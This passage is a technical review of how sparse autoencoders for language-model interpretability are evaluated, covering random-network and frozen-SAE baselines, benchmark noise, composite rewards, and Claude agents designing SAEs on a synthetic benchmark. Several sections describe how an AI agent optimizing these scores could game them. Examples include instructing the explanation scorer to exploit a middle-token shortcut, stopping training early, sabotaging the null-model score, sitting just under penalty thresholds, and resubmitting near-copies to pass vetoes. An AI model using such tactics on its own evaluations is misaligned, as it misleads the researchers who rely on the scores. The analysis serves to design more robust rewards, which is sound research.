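Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that SAEs on trained networks find only trivial latents, and their entropy results point the other way. The latents from random networks aren't necessarily wrong, because a random network does carry information about which token it is reading, and a latent for "papers" may describe that information accurately. The experiment also compares networks rather than SAEs, so the scores may still be useful for choosing between two SAEs trained on the same network.

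A common reply is that single-token latents account for the whole result, because they are the easiest latents to explain and researchers already knew that random networks produce many of them. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a randomized one-layer model and found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX, code and other contexts, and the researchers could not make sense of them. The entropy results fit this account well, but not every explanation in the paper's samples simply names a token. For example, the explainer described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

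But the reply explains why the score fails without fixing it. If single-token latents are enough to produce a high average, then we cannot use the average to distinguish a dictionary of tokens from a dictionary of learned concepts, which is the problem Heap and colleagues raise.

Some earlier studies did find a gap between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' auto-interpretability scores distinguished their trained one-layer model from a random one. This may not contradict the Pythia results, since Heap and colleagues also found larger gaps in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that board games differ from language. A rare word is a sparse feature of the text before any network processes it, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork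 may not be rare. The chess study also compared latents with known properties of the board, which is a stricter test than asking whether a latent has some pattern that a language model can describe.

Scores that involve the network's outputs may also do better. Paulo and colleagues tested intervention scoring, which measures how well an explanation of a latent predicts the change in a model's text when researchers activate that latent. Latents from a trained SAE scored clearly differently from latents in a randomly initialized SAE. However, this comparison randomized the SAE rather than the network, so it doesn't show how a single-token latent would score.

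Removing the written explanation is less likely to help. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows an evaluator four excerpts on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and the evaluator has to find the intruder. People succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. This method keeps a badly written explanation from lowering a latent's score. But the test highlights the firing tokens, so a latent for the word "papers" should pass almost every time. Paulo and Belrose applied the test only to SAEs on one trained model.

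### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained network and randomize the SAE instead. They compare ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE trains.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
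- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the thresholds and the decoder train.

If standard metrics measure what an SAE has learned, the restricted versions should do much worse. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of probes that use a single latent. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents between two inputs changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

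| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

To measure auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 latents from each SAE and then predicted which of 100 excerpts would activate each latent. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88. With a Frozen Encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

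According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing result comes from the Frozen Decoder and the causal editing result from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so no single restricted SAE matches the trained one on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better in all 30 on explained variance.

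The restricted SAEs are also less random than their names imply. Probing and auto-interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their good scores may only mean that the encoder has learned something. The Frozen Encoder is the more informative baseline for these two measures, and it does clearly worse. Its probing accuracy is above the 0.5 expected from guessing by 62 percent as much as the trained SAE's. That is still a lot for random directions, but with tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

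The Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn a good deal about directions too. Let $w_0$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

A decoder vector that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that direction. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any random starting direction, but this doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6 after training. Their stricter version raises the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with such a feature. This reduced explained variance to 0.691 and probing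 to 0.637, while causal editing fell only to 0.681.

In some comparisons, a fully trained SAE scores only slightly higher than a broken one. On Llama 3 8B, one Frozen Decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

### Nine percent of the features at 71 percent of the variance

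Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each input contained 20 features on average, and the SAEs had the right number of latents and the right L0. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43 percent.

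The combination of 9 percent and 71 percent is less strange than it sounds, because the features are so unequal. Their frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$. The most common 9 percent therefore account for a share of all firings equal to

$$1 - 10^{-0.09 \times 4.3} \approx 0.59$$

An SAE that learns only these features already reconstructs most of its input. The comparison with TopK is more worrying. One SAE recovered roughly five times as many features as another at the same L0 and about the same explained variance, so the two would have had equal frontier scores.

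The result was starker when all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in letting some inputs use more latents than others. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

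This is an unusually hard test. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.1, so 20 active features cause interference of about 0.5 along the direction of another feature. With more than 3,000 absent features, dozens will look as strong as one that is present. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so random overlap would be several times weaker at the same L0. The training setup may also matter. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last in similarity to the true features, although it was the best design on a related measure in the benchmark's original evaluation.

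On real activations, restricted TopK SAEs were again competitive with trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the synthetic data. But they also argue that these metrics don't measure whether an SAE has recovered real features. If so, similar scores can't show that TopK has failed to recover them.

An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that they do, which fits the evidence better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench, cites the result without disputing it. It estimates that two single auto-interpretability scores must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. By that standard, the gap between 0.87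 and 0.90 is probably real, though the two papers score latents somewhat differently.

### Scoring without reading the explanation

A null model that ignores the explanation can also score well on fuzzing tests. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. In the tests where the latent fires, the excerpt is 17 tokens long and usually has the strongest firing in the middle. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the explanation or the text, was right 97.9 percent of the time, averaged equally over positive and negative examples. The language models that did the original scoring were right 83.8 percent of the time.

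Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the scoring code. Placing the marks at random positions in the negative examples instead would lower the rule's accuracy to 88.0 percent. A rule that ignores the marks' positions and only counts them still reached 96.9 percent.

The language models showed little sign of using the shortcut. In the few examples where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. On ordinary text without the shortcut, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right explanation and 0.013 when given the explanation for a different latent. The explanations therefore carry information, and comparing them with shuffled ones is a simple way to check this.

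Optimization could change this. Chen trained a small scoring model on the stored excerpts, and it lost 63 percent of its score on ordinary text. A copy trained without explanations still reached 83 percent of the original's score on held-out excerpts. An agent that writes explanations could exploit the same weakness by telling the scoring model to accept marks in the middle of the excerpt. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent workflow that tests and refines explanations and can rank them by metrics including fuzzing, so such an agent would already have a score to optimize.

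### Subtracting the null model's score

The frontier score depends little on whether a network has learned anything, since explained variance at a given L0 can be similar for trained and random weights. An agent working on one trained network can't exploit this directly, but it has no reason to favor latents for learned concepts over latents for tokens, because the variance explained by either counts the same. If the agent can choose which layer to study, it might pick one where token identity makes reconstruction easy.

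Explained variance was lower for every frozen SAE, so an agent rewarded for sparsity and reconstruction would not choose to freeze its decoder. If it were rewarded for auto-interpretability instead, it would have much less reason to avoid the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

An evaluator might try to fix the problem by training each design on both the real network and a random one, and rewarding the difference:

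$$R = \text{EV}_{\text{trained}} - \text{EV}_{\text{random}}$$

Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's would remove credit for improvements that help equally on both, such as extra latents for single tokens. If a wider dictionary raised explained variance from 0.75 to 0.80 on the trained network and from 0.70 to 0.75 on the random one, the reward would stay at 0.05.

But the agent could raise $R$ by doing worse on the random network. A design that scores 0.78 on the trained network and 0.60 on the random one earns 0.18, more than three times as much as the better SAE. The agent could do this by choosing an initialization or learning rate that suits only the trained activations. The evaluator could prevent this by measuring the random network's score once, with a fixed SAE, and subtracting that number from every candidate's score, but subtracting a constant doesn't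 change how the candidates rank, so the agent would behave as if there were no null model.

Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's would also leave most of the other failures in place. On the trained network, an SAE improves its score by absorbing the direction for "starts with S" into the latent for "short". A network with random embeddings has no such direction, so its score includes no such gain, and subtracting it leaves the trained network's gain intact. The same is true of blending learned features that occur together. The difference between two scores is also noisier than either one, and computing it requires at least one additional training run per design.

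Using a random network with trained embeddings as the null model removes credit for what the embeddings have learned, while using one with random embeddings does not. Neither choice is right for every purpose, because researchers sometimes want to find latents for single tokens.

Null models are probably more useful as a check on the finalists than as part of the reward. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted SAEs alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric separately, with several seeds where possible. An evaluator could add a random network and compare individual latents, looking for ones with both high token entropy and good explanations. Rewarding entropy directly would be a mistake, because an agent could raise it with latents that fire on unrelated tokens, as the latents in the noise control do.

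## Whether adding more metrics repairs the reward

Most of the failures that raise the frontier score ought to lower some other measure of an SAE. Absorption lowers a latent's recall, for example, and blending makes steering less precise. An evaluator could therefore reward an agent on several measures at once, so that it loses elsewhere what it gains from a failure. If measure $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the reward and a failure changes it by $\Delta m_j$, the failure stops paying when

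$$\sum_j w_j\,\Delta m_j < 0$$

The sum includes explained variance, so adding metrics repairs the reward only if the losses on the other measures outweigh the gain in reconstruction. The evaluator must also be able to detect those losses in a practical number of runs.

### SAEBench's eight measures

SAEBench is the obvious place to look for extra measures. Karvonen and colleagues chose eight because they thought that no single one was adequate:

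| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction |
| Auto-interpretability | how well a written explanation predicts where a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | whether other latents take over cases that a first-letter latent misses |
| RAVEL | whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city, such as its country, but not others |
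| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether deleting a few latents removes a classifier's bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether deleting the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier |

For SCR, a researcher trains a probe to recognize a profession from examples in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe relies partly on gender. The researcher then zeroes the $N$ latents most associated with gender. The bias lowers the probe's accuracy, and the score is the share of that loss that zeroing the latents recovers. TPP uses a separate probe for each of several professions. The researcher zeroes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, and the score is how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others do on average.

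Karvonen and colleagues ran these tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Gains on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to gains on the other measures. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth. Yet Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures in the typical L0 range. Wide L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best one-latent probing results, despite their poor reconstruction.

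A reward based on all eight measures would therefore favor different designs from the frontier score. But Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. The weights would also affect which L0 the reward favors, since TPP and RAVEL scores were unexpectedly higher at L0 values above 400, while a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret.

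### How reliable the measures are

Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best were SCR and TPP, and Chanin has since recommended that nobody use either. The recommendation comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit from May 2026 that sets five requirements for a measure of SAE quality:

1. It should give higher scores to SAEs that are closer to the true features, where these are known.
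2. It should rise as an SAE trains.
3. It should give nearly the same result when someone repeats it on the same SAE.
4. It should separate different SAEs by more than its own noise.
5. It should rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

The audit covers sparse probing, auto-interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It leaves out absorption because that metric measures one failure rather than overall quality.

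Chanin's first test was to evaluate one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. If the standard deviation of the five scores is $s$, then two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before we can be 95 percent confident that the difference is real. The SAE in this test had about 65,000 latents.

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
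|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Three other SAEs, including one on GPT-2 and one on Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar pattern.

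In the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. SCR scores with the standard setting of ten latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. An agent rewarded on such a measure could raise its score by stopping training early.

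These four SAEs differed a lot, but an agent's search consists mostly of small changes. Chanin therefore also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many cut-offs the loss used at each step, with three training seeds per variant. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated what share of the variance came from the choice of variant rather than from the seed or the point in training. Only seven scores had a share above 0.20, a level that noise alone reaches less than once in a thousand trials. The audit calls four of the seven core reconstruction metrics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between input and reconstruction, and the share of live latents, though the last doesn't really measure reconstruction. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

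On every seed, all four core metrics ranked the variant with the fewest cut-offs highest, but the five-latent version of sae-probes ranked a different variant highest. The measures ranked the four Matryoshka variants almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four SAEs that differed more.

The third test checked the measures against known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench and compared how each measure ranked them with their ranking by MCC, which measures how well decoder directions match the true features. Sparse probing agreed well with MCC, with a correlation of 0.87 when the probe used 16 latents to detect logical combinations of features. For TPP with ten latents, the correlation was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten latents, a perfect SAE built from the true features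 scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Sparse probing can also miss differences in SAE quality. With 16 latents per probe, nearly all the SAEs detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing also tracked F1 less well than MCC, probably because a probe can set its own threshold and ignore a latent's weak false firings. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so the synthetic data could not test them.

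The audit rates the validity of reconstruction metrics as "high" but gives no correlation for them. That rating is hard to reconcile with the results on SynthSAEBench, where Matching Pursuit SAEs had high explained variance but matched the true features poorly. Explained variance has little noise, but it may not measure how well an SAE recovers the true features.

### What a weighted sum rewards

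A simple model shows how noise can lead an agent back to the frontier. Suppose an evaluator adds explained variance to one other measure, after dividing each by its standard deviation across candidate SAEs so that the units don't matter. Let $r$ be how well a candidate reconstructs and $q$ how faithful its latents are, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Explained variance measures $r$ with almost no noise, since training seeds contributed nearly nothing to its variance in the audit. In the other measure, only a share $h$ of the variance reflects $q$, and the rest is noise $\varepsilon$. The reward is then

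$$R = r + \sqrt{h}\,q + \sqrt{1-h}\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose also that designs that reconstruct better tend to be less faithful, with a correlation of $-c$ between $r$ and $q$. The covariance between the reward and faithfulness is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R, q) = \sqrt{h} - c$$

If $c$ is larger than $\sqrt{h}$, choosing the candidate with the highest reward makes the latents less faithful on average, even though half of the reward is supposed to measure faithfulness. The table shows the results when an agent picks the best of 100 candidates and $c = 0.3$. The values of $h$ for the named measures are the shares from the audit's Matryoshka comparison, and the other assumptions are illustrative.

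| Measure added to explained variance | $h$ | Change in reconstruction | Change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | +2.51 | −0.75 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | +1.71 | −0.14 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | +1.69 | 0.00 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.16 | +1.66 | +0.19 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 | +1.63 | +0.38 |
| a noise-free measure | 1.00 | +1.48 | +1.48 |

Adding any of these measures is better than using explained variance alone. But with the real measures, reconstruction still improves at least four times as much as faithfulness. The model also favors the added measures, because it treats all the signal in the second measure as faithfulness, and the synthetic tests contradict this assumption for SCR.

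The bias comes from the scaling, not the noise itself, because dividing a noisy measure by its standard deviation shrinks the real differences along with the noise. An evaluator who knew $h$ could undo this by multiplying the one-latent probing term by $1/\sqrt{h}$, or about 4.5. Reconstruction and faithfulness would then improve equally, but only by 0.39 each, because the winning candidate would depend mostly on noise. Reinforcement learning over many episodes could average out this noise, but the evaluator would still need a good estimate of $h$, and the audit's estimates use three seeds per variant.

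A reward can also drift back toward the sparsity-reconstruction frontier when the evaluator includes a sparsity term. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) builds a composite score from pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. One term measures how differently the most responsive latent fires on the two stories, and another measures how far a latent's activity on that subject differs from its average. The sum of the two had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's interpretability scores. Subtracting 0.25 times a sparsity term, which penalizes SAEs with more active latents, raised the correlation to 0.71. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement. That is reasonable for predicting another benchmark's results, but using the score as a reward would directly encourage an agent to lower L0, which tends to increase absorption and blending.

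Measures that hardly respond to design changes cause the same problem. Yin and colleagues designed the Rational SAE, which replaces the encoder's fixed nonlinearity with a ratio of two polynomials with learned coefficients. On one L1 SAE for Pythia 160M, this change cut the squared error by 75 percent at the same L0. To check feature quality, they trained probes on another L1 SAE for the same model and on its rational version. Average accuracy was 93.69 percent for the original and 93.71 percent for the rational version. Adding this accuracy to a reward based on explained variance would thus still have rewarded the agent almost entirely for reconstruction.

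The result may mean only that the better reconstruction did no harm, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that it made the latents more interpretable. But their probes could use every latent in the dictionary, so they could recognize a concept equally well whether one latent represented it or fifty did. They would therefore miss most splitting and absorption.

### More datasets, more seeds and vetoes

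Using more datasets helps considerably. With one latent per probe, the standard deviation between repeated evaluations fell from 0.009 with sparse probing to 0.001 with sae-probes, and the share of variance that came from the choice of variant rose from 0.05 to 0.27. Part of the improvement may come from how sae-probes tunes its probes. But even 113 datasets cover only concepts that somebody has labelled, and an agent could learn to produce SAEs that represent those concepts well and others poorly. Keeping some datasets secret for the final evaluation would reveal this.

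Repeating the evaluation with more seeds takes little compute, but it doesn't remove the noise from training. In the Matryoshka comparison, the training seed accounted for 71 percent of the variance in one-latent sparse probing. If the noise is independent between runs, an evaluator would need to train each candidate about six times for this measure to be as informative as five-latent sae-probes on a single run. Each of those SAEs took about three hours to train on an H100 GPU, so training one candidate six times would take about 18 hours.

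A third option is to replace the weights with minimum standards. The agent would maximize explained variance but could only submit SAEs that met the standard on every other measure. This avoids having to decide how much absorption to accept for each extra point of explained variance. It should work well for large differences, such as the roughly tenfold gap in absorption between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs.

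However, the agent has no reason to do better than the minimum. In Jin and colleagues' tests of different penalty strengths, an agent maximizing the KL score under a limit of 0.15 on absorption would choose an SAE with an absorption of 0.135, although another with 0.059 had nearly the same KL score. Repeated attempts also weaken a veto. An SAE whose true score is one standard deviation below the minimum passes 16 percent of the time, but at least one of ten nearly identical copies passes 82 percent of the time. Stricter limits would reject more good SAEs. If ten independent vetoes each wrongly rejected a good SAE 5 percent of the time, only 60 percent of good SAEs would pass them all.

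The vetoes must also test both the encoder and the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent added another latent's direction. Sparse probing fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and auto-interpretability stayed at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. SCR may therefore still help reject broken SAEs, even though it ranks working ones poorly. Explained variance would also detect a shuffled decoder, but it would reward a blended one, so a set of vetoes needs at least one test like RAVEL that intervenes on the model.

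### Interpretability and steering

Even a noise-free interpretability score would help only if interpretable latents were also useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this for steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They steered the model with 100 latents from each SAE, one at a time, while it answered instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the latent's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

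The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, which means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65 percent of the time. Some of this association may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation was 0.165, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 but slightly negative at 520 and 820.

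Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised average steering scores on the three models from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. The improvement had a correlation of −0.069 with interpretability, and they infer that interpretability and steering performance diverge further among the latents that steer best. That inference seems too strong because they measured the percentage gain over each SAE's earlier score, and an SAE that already steered well had less room to improve. The selected latents of interpretable SAEs could still steer better than those of other SAEs.

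The weak correlation between auto-interpretability and steering performance is still a problem for a composite reward. If researchers want SAEs for steering, an auto-interpretability term would give the agent only a weak incentive to improve steering, so they should include steering performance in the reward.

### Averages that overlook the busiest latents

Most of these measures give every latent equal weight or sample latents at random. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this hides problems in the latents that matter most. They say that a good dictionary should have one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent, cover all the concepts, contain no dead latents, and use few latents per input. They then evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked each one's latents by dominance, the latent's average share of the total activation:

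$$\bar{\rho}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right]$$

In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8 percent of the activation on each input. As with dense latents, an unweighted average of readability over the whole dictionary would barely change if all ten were unreadable.

One test of whether a latent stands for one concept had a language model read an explanation of the latent and rank three excerpts by how strongly the latent fired on them. Guessing would give the right order 17 percent of the time. The model ranked the excerpts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. This small gap remained with longer explanations and in comparisons between latents that fired equally often, but it was absent for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

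Dominant latents were also more redundant. In the median SAE, those in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average live latent, counting two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Some of these pairs showed what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which latents with nearly the same decoder direction fire in different contexts. In one SAE on Pythia 160M, for example, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active had almost the same effect on the model's output.

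Sharding resembles a split in which all the pieces keep the original direction. It leaves reconstruction and L0 unchanged and can put dead latents to use, which raises the share of live latents. In Chanin's audit, that share separated the Matryoshka variants better than any other score. Sharding could therefore raise an agent's reward clearly and consistently if the composite includes that share. The auto-interpretability term might reward sharding too, since a latent that fires in only one context is often easier to explain.

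Zhang and Wang recommend checking interpretability and redundancy separately for dominant latents. If these checks were part of the reward, an agent could split a dominant latent into pieces until none was dominant. A penalty on near-duplicates would discourage this, but if it applied only above a fixed similarity threshold of 0.7, the agent could keep the similarity between pieces at 0.69. A penalty that rises gradually with similarity would be harder to avoid.

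## What agents have done when given these scores

The predictions above about what an agent would do with a score are based mostly on SAEs designed by people. In 2026, researchers also let agents design SAEs. In two of these searches, they scored the agents on known synthetic features, so the agents had no reason to trade faithful latents for better reconstruction. In a third, the main objective was the sparsity-reconstruction frontier.

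### Claude on SynthSAEBench

In Chanin's March 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88, the best published result, to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, F1 reached 0.97, about the same as the logistic regression probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

Five changes produced the gain:

- **A falling $k$.** Training starts with more active latents than the target and reduces the number linearly.
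- **Partly separated Matryoshka groups.** The smaller groups of latents no longer receive gradients from the intermediate groups, only from their own reconstruction and the full one.
- **Sorting by frequency.** The SAE reorders its latents by how often they fire before it computes the nested losses, so a latent that learns a common concept late in the order does not have to unlearn it.
- **A tilted loss, called TERM.** Inputs with a large loss count for more.
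- **A LISTA encoder.** The SAE corrects its first estimate of the latent activations before reconstructing the input.

The first change fits the finding that SAEs recover the true features when L0 starts too high and falls, but not when it starts too low and rises. The tilted loss replaces the average loss over a batch of $N$ inputs with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

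For small $t$, this is roughly the average loss plus $t/2$ times the variance of the loss across the batch. Claude used a $t$ of about 0.002, and the improvement was minor.

Claude found the tilted loss and LISTA in published papers without prompting from Chanin, who had not heard of LISTA before. Many of the other ideas were already options in Chanin's code or came from a list of suggestions that Chanin edited while the agent ran. Chanin wasn't sure that Claude would have thought of them on its own.

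### How the LISTA encoder works

When two directions overlap, a standard encoder's activation for each latent also picks up part of the other's feature. An older algorithm for sparse coding, ISTA, corrects this by repetition. It reconstructs the input from its current estimate, measures the error along each dictionary direction, adjusts the estimate and sets small values to zero. LISTA, from 2010, replaces the fixed weights in this procedure with learned ones, so that a few rounds are enough. In an SAE, one round has the form

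$$f \leftarrow \sigma\big(f + \eta\, W_{\text{enc}}(x - \hat{x})\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Claude reused the same encoder weights in each round and trained the whole SAE through the corrections. A single round with $\eta = 0.3$ worked best.

For example, take three latents with the correct directions, each of length 1, where every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.15. The encoder and decoder directions are the same, and there are no biases. The first two features are present at strength 1 and the third is absent. If all three latents can fire, their activations are:

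| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| After one correction | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| After many corrections | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| True strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

More rounds help here because every feature in the input has its own latent. The SAEs on SynthSAEBench have too few latents for that, so the reconstruction error always includes features that no latent represents. Further corrections can reduce this error by activating latents that only overlap with the missing features. Training can also adjust the dictionary so that combinations of these latents reduce the error more, since the gradients pass through every round.

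This is probably why, in Chanin's follow-up tests, using more than three rounds raised explained variance but made the latents worse. Learning $\eta$ or giving each round its own encoder weights tended to have the same effect. Chanin suspects the SAE was exploiting correlations between features or noise from superposition, as Matching Pursuit SAEs do.

### A second search with the same target

Two weeks before Chanin's post appeared, Bart Bussmann, the first author of the Matryoshka SAE paper, had also set a group of Claude agents to work on SynthSAEBench. They found a different solution and reached an F1 of 0.989. Their method leaves training alone and prunes the active latents afterwards. For each one, it computes

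$$s_i = (x - \hat{x}) \cdot d_i + f_i\,\|d_i\|^2$$

and silences the latent if $s_i$ is below a threshold. The score measures how much of direction $d_i$ remains in the input after subtracting what all the other latents contribute. In the example above, the first estimate gives scores of 0.93 for latents 1 and 2 and −0.05 for latent 3, so a threshold of zero silences only the latent whose feature is absent. On the benchmark, pruning removed about a third of the active latents.

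The result is higher than the 0.974 of the logistic regression probes, even though the SAE never sees the labels. Each probe detects its feature using a single weighted sum of the activation vector, while the pruning rule can first subtract the other features that the SAE has found, which removes much of their interference.

Pruning can also improve the frontier score. In the example, silencing latent 3 lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.05 and uses one fewer latent. F1 and the frontier score conflict when a latent's false firing helps reconstruct a feature that the dictionary lacks. Silencing that latent improves F1 but raises the error, so an agent guided by the frontier score might leave the latent active.

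Both searches improved F1 by correcting the encoder's first estimate. This suggests that the one-step encoder is a weakness on this benchmark, but both used the same synthetic dataset.

### What carried over to language models

Chanin has not been able to show that Claude's changes help on language models. LISTA with $\eta = 0.3$ seemed to break language-model SAEs, and with smaller values Chanin couldn't distinguish the effect from noise. SAEBench's metrics often moved in opposite directions, with TPP rising while SCR fell. Testing one design change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing. Chanin thinks the frequency sorting is almost certainly an improvement but has not proved it. Bussmann had not tried the pruning rule on language-model SAEs.

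Chanin suspects that Claude partly overfitted to the one synthetic model and plans to build several with different properties. A commenter suggested having a second agent look for versions of the dataset on which the new SAEs fail. Scoring an agent on true features removes the incentive to blend latents for better reconstruction, but the agent can still overfit to the dataset that supplies those features.

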